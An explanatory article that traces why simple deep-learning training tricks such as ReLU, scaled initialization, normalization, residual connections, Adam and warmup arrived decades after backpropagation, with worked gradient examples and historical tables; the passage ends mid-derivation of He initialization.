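# Why simple deep learning training tricks arrived decades after backpropagation

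## What are these training tricks, and why is their timing a puzzle?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. Nearly all of it relies on backpropagation, which calculates how each adjustable number in a network affects the network's error. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) brought the procedure to wide attention, though others had reached versions of it independently. But deep networks stayed hard to train for another two decades. Training them became routine after researchers adopted a handful of small changes, most of them between 2010 and 2017: a simpler activation function, better-scaled starting weights, normalization layers, residual connections, the Adam optimizer, and rules for changing the learning rate during training. Each takes a line or two of mathematics, and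 current language models still use most of them or close descendants.

### Units, layers and weights

A neural network is a large formula made of many small, similar parts called units. Each unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant (the bias). This sum is the unit's total input. The unit then puts it through a nonlinear function, the activation function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

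Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers between them are called hidden layers, and a network's depth is its number of layers. The activation function makes depth worthwhile, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Without this nonlinear step between layers, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer could.

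The networks of 1986 were tiny. One that Rumelhart and colleagues trained needed only two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on/off inputs was mirror-symmetric, and it learned this in 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs. Another, with five layers, learned the relationships in two family trees. By contrast, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained an image classifier with 152 layers.

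### Loss, gradient and learning rate

To improve a network one needs a number for how wrong it is. That number is the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight rises slightly. If the gradient is positive, lowering the weight helps, and if it is negative, raising it does. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the helpful direction:

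new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Too small a rate wastes computation, while too large a rate overshoots and can leave the network worse than before.

Getting the gradients is the computationally demanding part. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to get them all in one sweep from the output back to the input, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. Nudging each weight in turn and recomputing the output would instead take 60 million recomputations for a single step in a network with 60 million weights.

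Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradients over all their training cases before changing any weights, which is wasteful with large datasets. Modern practice is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. Kaiming He and colleagues trained their image networks on 1.28 million images in minibatches of 256, so each full pass through the data, or epoch, took 5,000 steps.

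### One training step by hand

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input x, one hidden unit, one output y, two weights and no biases. The hidden unit's activation function is max(0, a), where a is the unit's total input, so it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In this example, x = 2, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, and the correct answer is 4. The loss is half the squared error.

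The forward pass computes the output:

- total input: a = w₁ × x = 0.5 × 2 = 1
- hidden unit: h = max(0, 1) = 1
- output: y = w₂ × h = 3 × 1 = 3
- loss: ½ × (3 − 4)² = 0.5

The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input. Each line reuses an earlier one:

- gradient for y: 3 − 4 = −1
- gradient for w₂: −1 × h = −1
- gradient for h: −1 × w₂ = −3
- gradient for a: −3 × (slope of the activation function at a, here 1) = −3
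- gradient for w₁: −3 × x = −6

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should rise. With a learning rate of 0.01, w₁ becomes 0.56 and w₂ becomes 3.01. Running the network again gives h = 1.12 and y ≈ 3.37, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.20. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move in the same direction but ten times as far, to 1.1 and 3.1. The output jumps to 6.82, and the loss rises to almost 4.

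The gradient for w₁ is a product that includes the weight w₂ and the slope of the activation function, and every additional layer multiplies in one more weight and one more slope. In the 1980s the usual activation function was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope never exceeds 0.25, and it falls to about 0.2 at a total input of 1 and below 0.007 at 5. Ten sigmoid layers with weights around 1 therefore shrink the gradient to a millionth of its size at best, so the early layers hardly change. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. If the weights are large enough, the product grows instead and training becomes unstable.

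### What the tricks change

Each trick alters one piece of that calculation.

The first of these tricks was an activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, used it in a type of network that learns patterns from unlabelled data. The ReLU is the max(0, a) from the worked example, and its slope is 1 for every positive input. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, then used it in deep networks trained only on labelled examples.

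A network's initial weights have to be random, because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical. The open question was how large the random weights should be. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) tied their variance to the number of units in the layers on either side, so that signals would stay roughly the same size going forwards and backwards. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) adapted the rule to the ReLU by doubling the variance, because a ReLU zeroes about half of its inputs and so halves the average squared signal.

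Good starting weights put each unit's total input in a sensible range, but they don't keep it there as training changes the weights. Normalization layers keep it there throughout training. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescaled each unit's total input to mean 0 and variance 1 across the minibatch, then applied a learned scale and shift. This matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in 14 times fewer steps. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, instead computed the mean and standard deviation over all the units of one layer for a single example, so the minibatch size no longer matters.

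Residual connections give the signal a route around a small block of layers. In their paper on residual learning, He and colleagues added the block's input to its output, so the block has to learn only the difference between its input and the desired output. The addition brings no new parameters and almost no extra computation.

The remaining changes are to the step itself. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives each weight its own step size. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), corrects both for starting at zero, and divides m by the square root of v. On the first step of the worked example, Adam would move both weights by the same distance, although one gradient is six times the other.

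A learning-rate schedule changes the overall step size during training. In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal, Dollár and colleagues trained an image network on 256 processors, using minibatches of 8,192 images and a proportionally higher learning rate. Steps of that size did damage at the start, when the network was changing fastest, so the team raised the rate gradually over the first five epochs, a technique called warmup. After warmup, the rate usually falls, often along a cosine curve that Loshchilov and Hutter proposed in *SGDR* (2016). Warmup is still used, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 to 5 percent of all steps as its typical length when training a language model from scratch.

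By 2017 one design combined nearly all of these tricks. *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has ReLUs inside its layers, a residual connection around each sub-layer, and layer normalization after each residual connection. Vaswani and colleagues trained it with Adam, raising the learning rate for 4,000 steps to a peak of about 0.0007 in the base model, then lowering it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number.

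The table lists the tricks by date. In the formulas, n_in is the number of units feeding into a layer, n_out is the number of units in the layer, t is the current step, and T is the length of the run or, for warmup, of the warmup phase.

| Trick | Rule | Paper that made it standard | Year | Years after 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | output = max(0, a) | Nair and Hinton | 2010 | 24 |
| Scaled starting weights | variance = 2 / (n_in + n_out) | Glorot and Bengio | 2010 | 24 |
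| Adam | w ← w − rate × m / (√v + tiny constant) | Kingma and Ba | 2014 | 28 |
| Starting weights for ReLUs | standard deviation = √(2 / n_in) | He and colleagues | 2015 | 29 |
| Batch normalization | (a − minibatch mean) / minibatch standard deviation, then a learned scale and shift | Ioffe and Szegedy | 2015 | 29 |
| Residual connection | output = F(x) + x | He and colleagues | 2015 | 29 |
| Layer normalization | (a − layer mean) / layer standard deviation, then a learned scale and shift | Ba and colleagues | 2016 | 30 |
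| Cosine schedule | rate = min + ½ (max − min)(1 + cos(πt/T)) | *SGDR* | 2016 | 30 |
| Linear warmup | rate = max × t/T until t = T | Goyal and colleagues; Vaswani and colleagues | 2017 | 31 |

### The puzzle and three ways to read it

A researcher in 1986 could have understood and programmed every rule in the table. The hardest mathematics involved is a variance, and each rule takes a line or two of code. Several are simpler than what they replaced. For example, max(0, a) is easier to write and faster to compute than a sigmoid. Yet the rules caught on 24 to 31 years later, all nine within eight years of one another. The 1986 paper was already compatible with some of them. It allowed any activation function with a bounded slope, started from small random weights, let connections skip layers, and in one experiment doubled the step size after the first 20 passes. The table's dates mark when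 each method caught on, and several of the ideas have older relatives, so the puzzle is why so few people used them earlier.

One possible explanation is that the field overlooked them. People can miss a simple idea for decades, and how simple it looks afterwards doesn't show how hard it was to find. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, takes this view of weight scaling, the ReLU and adaptive step sizes. If it is right, someone who knew about the ReLU in 1990 could have trained markedly better networks on the computers of the time.

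Another possibility is that the ideas were known but went unused. In that case they should appear in papers from well before 2010, and we need to explain why readers passed over them. One possible reason is that neural networks had gone out of fashion. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, many researchers had left them by 2008 for support vector machines, a mathematically tidier way of classifying data. With few people training deep networks, even a good trick for training them may have found few users.

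The tricks may also have had little value until networks were large. AlexNet set off the deep learning boom by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest. It had 60 million parameters, while a document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000, according to the same Understanding AI article. Training a network of AlexNet's size required graphics processors and a collection of labelled images that did not exist in the 1990s. If this explanation is right, researchers were not slow to find the tricks. Experiments can check it by testing whether each trick helps little on a network of 1990s size and more as networks get deeper and training runs get longer.

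The tricks in the table may have arrived late for different reasons. Large-minibatch warmup deals with a problem that hardly anyone had in 1995, because it arises when hundreds of processors train one network together. The ReLU, however, needs no special hardware.

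## Why did deep networks train badly before 2006, and how did the field respond?

A written explanation of why deep networks trained badly existed by 1991, almost two decades before the first of the tricks caught on. It starts from the product in the worked example above, where each extra layer multiplies the gradient by one more weight and one more slope.

### How the gradient shrinks or grows

In a chain with one unit per layer, unit k has the total input aₖ = wₖ × hₖ₋₁ and the output hₖ = f(aₖ), where f is the activation function and f′ its slope. Let δₖ stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to aₖ. A small change in aₖ₋₁ changes hₖ₋₁ by f′(aₖ₋₁) times as much, and wₖ multiplies that change again on its way into aₖ. Hence

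δₖ₋₁ = f′(aₖ₋₁) × wₖ × δₖ

Each further step back multiplies the gradient by another slope times weight. If this factor is typically below 1, the gradient vanishes, and if it is typically above 1, the gradient explodes. The table assumes that every unit is a sigmoid with a total input of zero, where the slope is at its maximum of 0.25.

| Weight | Factor per layer | After 5 layers | After 10 layers | After 20 layers |
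|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1/1,100,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1/32 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 | 3,300 |

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all weights, so a rate that suits the last layer leaves the first one practically frozen.

The factor of 1.5 in the bottom row is hard to reach because it requires a total input near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. If the previous unit outputs 0.5, a weight of 6 produces a total input of 3, where the slope is only 0.045 and the factor falls to 0.27. A bias of −3 would bring the total input back to zero, but a factor of 1.5 also magnifies small deviations from 0.5 in the forward pass. The outputs therefore drift from layer to layer and settle near 0.93 or 0.07, where the factor is 0.39 and the gradient vanishes. This is why gradients in sigmoid networks usually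 vanish, although they can explode.

Real layers have many units, so the gradient is a sum of such products over every path back through the network. Positive and negative products partly cancel, so the sum grows only with the square root of the number of paths.

### Hochreiter in 1991, Bengio and colleagues in 1994

Both early analyses dealt with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their units' outputs back in at the next step. Unrolled over time, a recurrent network is a very deep network with the same weights in every layer, so a sequence of 100 items means 100 layers.

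In his diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, Hochreiter (1991) examined why recurrent networks fail to learn that an early input matters for a late output. He estimated the average size of the error signal after it has travelled back some number of steps. For networks of more than a few units, each step multiplies the signal by about γ × β × √n, where γ is the average absolute weight, β is the average slope of the sigmoid, and n is the number of units. In his experiments, sigmoid outputs mostly stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, which gave him β = 0.22. He started training with γ = 0.1, so with 16 units the factor is 0.088, and less than a billionth of the signal is left after nine steps. Even γ = 1 gives a factor of only 0.88.

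He also found the opposite failure. When he held part of a network fixed, other weights sometimes grew until they overflowed the computer's number format, and a smaller learning rate only postponed this. A simple remedy for exploding gradients is to cap the size of the gradient before each step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio proposed it in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (2013), 22 years after the thesis.

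*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) reduced the problem of long-term dependencies to remembering a single bit. The first few inputs of a sequence determine which of two classes it belongs to, and the rest are noise. The network was one tanh unit feeding its own output back through a weight w. If w is above 1, the unit has two stable states, one positive and one negative, and can store the bit as its sign. A solution therefore exists with very few parameters, but training failed more often as sequences grew longer, and it rarely worked when the noise was strong or w started small.

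Bengio and colleagues explained the difficulty as a trade-off. A stored bit survives noise only if the unit pulls small disturbances back towards its stable state, multiplying them by less than 1 at each step. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same factors, so the gradient shrinks too. For example, with a weight of w = 1.25, the unit settles at an output of ±0.71, where each step multiplies the gradient by 0.62, leaving 0.0003 of it after 17 steps. If the factor is above 1, the gradient survives but noise soon destroys the memory. The gradient for w is the sum of contributions from all the time steps, so when the factor is below 1, recent steps far outweigh distant ones. Bengio and colleagues concluded that training became steadily less efficient as the time span grew, not that it was impossible.

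They also tested other training methods on three toy problems, with networks of one to five units:

- Simulated annealing, a form of random search, did well on all three problems but took at least ten times as long.
- A method that gave each weight its own step size, based on the curvature of the loss, consistently beat plain backpropagation. It still got worse as sequences lengthened.
- Units with a hard on/off threshold and a made-up substitute for the gradient did reasonably well everywhere, and much faster than annealing.

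The 1994 paper mentions deep networks without feedback in one sentence of its conclusion, noting that related problems may occur there. The product of weights and slopes also appears in these networks, but the trade-off mostly doesn't apply, because an image classifier doesn't need to hold a bit indefinitely against fresh noise and each of its layers has its own weights. The 1994 theorem doesn't rule out choosing the weights of such networks so that the factors stay near 1.

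### The turn to support vector machines

While researchers were diagnosing these problems in recurrent networks, a rival method appeared that had few of them. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) made SVMs practical for data that no boundary separates perfectly. If each example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, training looks for weights w and a constant b that make w · w as small as possible while satisfying yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1. Examples can violate this condition, but each violation adds a penalty weighted by a constant C.

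This problem is convex, meaning its loss surface is a single bowl, so standard software finds the one best answer. Neural networks that start from different random weights, by contrast, usually reach different solutions, and researchers in 1995 could not tell whether a bad result came from a bad idea or a bad run.

A straight boundary is too simple for most data, so Cortes and Vapnik's machine worked as if it had expanded each input into a list of products of its components. For inputs with 200 components, a boundary based on fourth- or fifth-degree products can involve a billion dimensions. But the solution depends on the examples only through their dot products, and a formula such as (u · v + 1)ᵈ gives the dot product in the expanded space directly. With this shortcut, called the kernel method, users had to choose only the kernel, its degree d, and C. With a neural network, they had to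 choose the number of layers and units, the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and when to stop training.

Support vector machines also had a theoretical guarantee. Only the training examples closest to the boundary between classes, the support vectors, determine where it lies. If the training data can be separated without errors, the expected test error is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this bound. Cortes and Vapnik found a ratio of 0.03 on one real problem. Neural networks had no comparable guarantee, and a digit classifier with 300 hidden units has about 238,000 parameters, four times as many as the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

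Error rates on the 10,000 MNIST test images, as they stood in 1998, show what each family could do:

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Neural network, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 3.05% |
| Support vector machine, standard | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, best variants | 0.8–1.0% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% |
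| LeNet-5, with artificially distorted extra images | 0.8% |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, with distorted images | 0.7% |

Ordinary neural networks did much worse than SVMs. Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small shared sets of weights, did at least as well as SVMs and needed far less computation. A standard SVM needed about 14 million multiply-adds per digit, while an early convolutional network with a 1.7 percent error rate needed about 100,000. But a convolutional network has the layout of images built into it, and an SVM came close to its accuracy without that. Someone with a new kind of data and no neural network specialist to help had good reason to choose the SVM.

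It is less clear why interest stayed low for so long, since neural networks had commercial success. According to Understanding AI, LeCun's networks at one point read more than 10 percent of the cheques deposited in the United States. But attempts on larger and more complex images went badly, and SVMs won the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011. Fei-Fei Li, who ran the contest, later wrote that she and most of her colleagues had thought of neural networks as a museum piece, "protected by velvet ropes". The article's author, a graduate student at Princeton in 2008, picked up the same attitude from a lecture and a textbook. These recollections are weaker evidence for the mid-1990s because they describe the years around 2010 and come from people who knew that neural networks later succeeded.

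### The repairs on offer: LSTM and pretraining

One of two solutions Hochreiter proposed in his thesis was a unit that passes the error back unchanged. If the unit feeds back to itself, this requires f′(a) × w = 1 for every input a, where f is the activation function and w is the weight of the self-connection. Only a linear function satisfies that, so he used a linear unit with the weight fixed at 1.0. The weight must be exact because, over 1,000 steps, a factor of 0.99 shrinks the signal to 0.00004 of its original size and a factor of 1.01 multiplies it by 21,000.

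That unit became the core of long short-term memory (LSTM), a 1997 recurrent network and a forerunner of residual connections. LSTM surrounds the linear unit with gates, small learned units whose outputs between 0 and 1 control what enters and leaves the memory. LSTMs could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, a history of his own laboratory's work, recalls that reviewers rejected an early version in 1995. He supervised Hochreiter's thesis and is a party to several credit disputes, so his history is best read as one side's account, but he has no obvious reason to invent a rejection.

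The thesis's other solution was to shorten the sequence. One network learns to predict the next input and passes on only the inputs it failed to predict, so a second network has fewer steps to look back over. When both were trained together, whatever the first network learned changed the second's inputs and therefore its behaviour. The first network was also trained to predict the second's behaviour, so this change gave it a large error and it unlearned what it had just learned. Schmidhuber suggested training one network at a time while keeping the other fixed. He writes that by 1993 a stack of such networks had solved a task more than 1,000 steps deep.

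In 2006 researchers applied a similar method to ordinary deep networks, which revived interest in them. Deep belief networks first learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The first layer learns to model the raw inputs, then stays fixed while the second learns to model the first layer's outputs, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts all the layers using labelled examples. During the layer-by-layer phase no error signal has to cross more than one layer, so the long product that makes gradients vanish never arises. When backpropagation runs, the weights already contain useful information that doesn't have to be learned through a vanishing gradient.

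For a few years many people took this to be the essence of deep learning. In an undated FAQ entry, *Why did it take so long for deep networks to be invented?*, Raschka still gives it as one of two main reasons for the field's leap, along with computing power. He also reports that people had earlier found no benefit in going beyond one to three hidden layers.

Unsupervised pretraining then fell out of common use surprisingly fast. Deep networks with ReLUs and well-scaled starting weights could be trained directly on labelled examples, which datasets such as ImageNet supplied. Schmidhuber dates his own laboratory's move to purely supervised training to 2006–2011, and AlexNet used no pretraining in 2012. Pretraining had been a laborious way to get good starting weights. Once a one-line formula provided them, pretraining's remaining advantage was that it could use unlabelled data, which helps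 most when labels are scarce. The "pretraining" of today's language models also uses unlabelled data, but it trains all the layers at once.

### Was the diagnosis enough to suggest the later remedies?

Hochreiter's analysis very nearly contained the rule for scaling starting weights. For the factor γ × β × √n to equal 1, γ must be 1/(β√n), so the weights should be inversely proportional to the square root of the layer's width, as in Glorot and Bengio's 2010 rule. Hochreiter also noted that starting weights near zero make the product tiny and the learning phase long. He explained the custom of using such weights as a way to avoid extreme values that training would have to undo. He thought it very hard to keep the product near 1, because it changes exponentially with the weights.

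He had a point about sigmoids. For 16 units, the formula gives an average weight of about 1.1, eleven times what he used. Weights that large push total inputs towards ±3, where the sigmoid's slope is about 0.05 instead of 0.22, so increasing the weights helps much less than the formula predicts. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 at zero, so the formula gives far smaller weights. The fix therefore required both larger weights and tanh units, and someone who tried only larger weights on a sigmoid network could reasonably have given up.

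The ReLU is a harder case. Hochreiter's condition f′(a) × w = 1 suggests using activation functions with a slope of 1, and he considered one that was linear around zero and steeper further out. But a ReLU has a slope of 0 for every negative input, so it blocks the gradient at about half the units. That would probably have looked like a step backwards to someone worried about vanishing slopes, and it takes an experiment to see that the remaining paths are enough to train the network.

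Neither analysis leads to batch normalization. Bengio and colleagues tried a version of step sizes tuned to each weight, the idea behind Adam, and reported that it helped but did not remove the problem, which gave others little reason to pursue the idea.

Researchers found a remedy for recurrent networks six years after the diagnosis, but took nineteen years to find one for other networks. People who worked on sequences could not avoid depth, since every time step added a layer. Those who classified digits could do well with two or three hidden layers or an SVM, so few of them had a pressing reason to find out what went wrong in networks with ten.

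## What did the ReLU and carefully scaled starting weights change?

In 2010 Glorot and Bengio studied what goes wrong as networks get deeper. They trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 1,000 units and recorded each layer's outputs and gradients during training. One of their datasets, Shapeset, came from a program that could generate unlimited small pictures of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. A network couldn't do badly on it by memorising a limited set of examples, so a high error pointed to a problem with training.

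The sigmoid networks did worst, and not only because the sigmoid's slope is small. With four hidden layers, the top layer's outputs fell to almost 0 early in training and stayed there until about epoch 100. With five, they never recovered. Glorot and Bengio hypothesized that the lower layers at first turn each picture into random numbers that don't help to identify the shapes. The error then shrinks fastest if the output layer ignores those numbers, so training pushes the top hidden layer's outputs towards 0. An output of 0 is at the steepest point of tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, but at the flat low end of the sigmoid. Almost no gradient passes from there to the layers below, so those layers stay random.

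### The slopes of sigmoid, tanh and ReLU

| Total input | Sigmoid slope | tanh slope | ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.420 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Tanh passes the gradient back at full strength when its input is near zero, but shrinks it more than the sigmoid does when the input is far from zero. A chain of ten tanh units with weights of 1 and total inputs around 1 shrinks the gradient about 6,000-fold. With the ReLU, which Fukushima had already used in 1969, only the weights can shrink or enlarge the gradient along the active units. Glorot and colleagues noted in 2011 that, for any single image, a ReLU network is a linear formula over the active units. The network is nonlinear overall because different images activate different units.

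### Zero slopes, dead units and the kink

If the ReLU's habit of blocking the gradient at about half of the units did harm, a smoother function ought to do better, and Glorot and colleagues tried one, the softplus, log(1 + eᵃ). It looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner, and its slope never quite reaches zero. A sharpness setting α turns it gradually into a ReLU. On NORB, a set of images of toys, the test error fell with every step towards the hard corner:

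| Function | Test error on NORB |
|---|---|
| Softplus, α = 1 | 17.68% |
| Softplus, α = 2 | 16.9% |
| Softplus, α = 3 | 16.66% |
| Softplus, α = 6 | 16.54% |
| ReLU | 16.40% |

"Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks" (2011) suggests that the gradient needs only some paths through active units, and that it may even help to correct only the units that contributed to the answer. In the paper's trained networks, 68 to 83 percent of the hidden outputs were zero, partly because training included a penalty on large outputs. On MNIST, accuracy held up until about 85 percent of the outputs were zero.

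A unit that is off for one image is normally on for others and learns from those, but a dead unit is off for every input. Its weights have zero gradient on every example, so gradient descent can't revive it unless changes in earlier layers happen to switch it on again. A single oversized step can kill a unit by pushing its bias far below zero. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) extends the definition to layers and networks. A layer is dead if all its units are, and one dead layer kills the whole network because later layers receive only zeros.

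A network can even be dead before training starts. If the random weights are symmetric around zero and the biases are zero, each unit is off for a given input with probability ½. All n units of a layer are off with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a signal survives k layers with probability (1 − 1/2ⁿ)ᵏ. With 30 layers, this probability is 2 percent for layers of three units and 97 percent for layers of ten, and with 100 units per layer, failure is practically impossible. *A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) shows more generally that the chance of a network being dead from the start tends to 1 as depth grows and to 0 as width grows. This made the ReLU a riskier choice for the tiny networks of the 1980s. The symmetry detector that Rumelhart and colleagues trained had two hidden units, and with ReLUs and zero biases, both would have been off at the start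 for a given input with probability ¼.

One simple precaution, used in AlexNet, is to set the starting biases in several layers to 1 so that the ReLUs there receive positive inputs early in training. Another is the leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a slope of 0.01 instead of 0. Maas, Hannun and Ng tested it on speech recognition in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (2013), and according to He and colleagues it made a negligible difference to accuracy. He and colleagues then let training choose the slope for negative inputs. On a 14-layer image classifier, replacing the ReLU's zero slope with learned slopes lowered the top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong, by only about one percentage point, from 33.82 to 32.64 percent. The learned slopes were about 0.6 in the first layer and mostly below 0.3 in later layers.

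The ReLU's slope is undefined at zero, so backpropagation has to use a chosen value there. Nair and Hinton used 0. In theory, any choice between 0 and 1 has a negligible effect, because a total input almost never equals zero exactly. But rounding makes exact zeros more common in 32-bit arithmetic than among real numbers. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found that at this precision the choice changed the computed gradients considerably in about half of the cases. The usual choice of 0 worked best with plain SGD, and batch normalization and Adam both reduced the effect of the choice.

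### Accuracy, pretraining and speed

Nair and Hinton arrived at the ReLU by an unusual route. They started from binary units, which switch on with a probability given by a sigmoid, and imagined an infinite number of copies of one unit with the same weights and ever lower biases. The expected number of copies that are on is almost exactly the softplus, and max(0, a) is a cheap approximation to that. They compared the two kinds of unit on a hard version of NORB with cluttered backgrounds:

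| Hidden layers | Pretraining | Binary units | ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| 1 | yes | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| 2 | none | 23.6% | 17.6% |
| 2 | both layers | 18.8% | 15.2% |

The ReLU helped networks with one hidden layer as well as those with two. A gradient that crosses only one hidden layer has little chance to vanish, so the ReLU must also have helped in some other way. Nair and Hinton point to how it handles brightness. If an image becomes twice as bright, a ReLU without a bias responds exactly twice as strongly, and this stays true through many layers. A binary unit loses this information about brightness because it can only be on or off.

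Kevin Jarrett and others had already tested several rectifying functions in convolutional networks in 2009, including max(0, a) and the absolute value of tanh, and found that they improved accuracy. AlexNet's designers were interested in how fast a network fits its training data, and they thought Jarrett's group had seen a different effect, because the main difficulty with the photo collection it used, Caltech-101, is overfitting.

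Glorot and colleagues asked whether ReLU networks still needed the layer-by-layer pretraining that had revived the field in 2006. They compared test errors on digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), distorted handwritten characters (NISTP) and NORB:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, no pretraining | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| tanh, pretraining | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
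| ReLU, no pretraining | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| ReLU, pretraining | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Without pretraining, ReLU networks did best on all four sets. On the two largest, NISTP and NORB, pretraining added nothing to a ReLU network, and the ReLU network without pretraining beat the pretrained tanh network. With only 10,000 labelled restaurant reviews and 300,000 unlabelled ones, pretraining still cut the typical error in predicting a reviewer's star rating from 0.83 to 0.75 stars. The table is limited evidence about the ReLU alone, because the networks had only two or three hidden layers and Glorot and colleagues multiplied the outputs of half the units by −1 to keep each layer's average near zero. But Jarrett, Kvukcuoglu and colleagues (2016) were coming to a similar view of pretraining. In *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition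 Architectures?*, which they wrote in 2011 and left unpublished for over four years, they noted that recent results suggested pretraining added little once a network had suitable activation functions.

The best-known measurement comes from AlexNet's designers, who trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 once with ReLUs and once with tanh, using the fastest learning rate for each. The ReLU network reached 25 percent training error in about one-sixth as many steps. They said the speedup varies with the design of the network, but ReLUs were consistently several times faster. AlexNet itself took five to six days to train on two graphics processors, so a sixfold slowdown would have meant about a month per attempt. Its designers said they could not have experimented with networks of that size using the older functions.

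The result soon carried over to speech recognition. In *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013) found that networks with ReLUs instead of sigmoids were simpler and faster to train and generalised better. Maas and colleagues trained networks on 300 hours of telephone conversations without pretraining, and the ReLU networks had error rates 2 percentage points lower than the sigmoid networks.

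### How large should the starting weights be?

Consider one unit with n inputs. Its total input is a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. The starting weights are random, independent of one another and of the inputs, and zero on average. Each product then has a mean of zero and a variance of Var(w) × mean(x²). Variances of independent terms add up, so

Var(a) = n × Var(w) × mean(x²)

The typical size of a unit's total input, a, grows with √n, where n is the number of inputs. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of typical size 1 and weights of typical size 1, its total input will typically be around 32 in magnitude, where tanh is almost completely flat.

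Glorot and Bengio applied this formula to tanh. Near zero, tanh(a) is almost equal to a, so the mean square of one layer's outputs is about the variance of its total inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance by n_in × Var(w), and the signal keeps its size if Var(w) = 1/n_in. In the backward pass, a unit sums the gradients from the n_out units it feeds, and the same argument gives Var(w) = 1/n_out. Both conditions hold only if the layers are equally wide, so Glorot and Bengio compromised with Var(w) = 2/(n_in + n_out).

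Researchers at the time usually drew weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. This range already accounted for the width of the layer, as rules from 1989 and 1998 had recommended, but its variance is only 1/(3n), so each layer cut the variance of the signal to a third. The signal's standard deviation therefore fell to 0.58 of its value at each layer, and to about 1/16 over five layers. Measurements on tanh networks just after initialization showed a similar loss. A small change in one layer's outputs reached the next layer at about half its size with the customary weights and at about 0.8 of its size with the new weights.

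He and colleagues redid the derivation for the ReLU. If a is symmetric around zero, max(0, a)² equals a² half of the time and 0 the other half, so mean(x²) = ½ × Var(a). Putting this into the formula gives

Var(a in this layer) = ½ × n_in × Var(w) × Var(a in the layer before)

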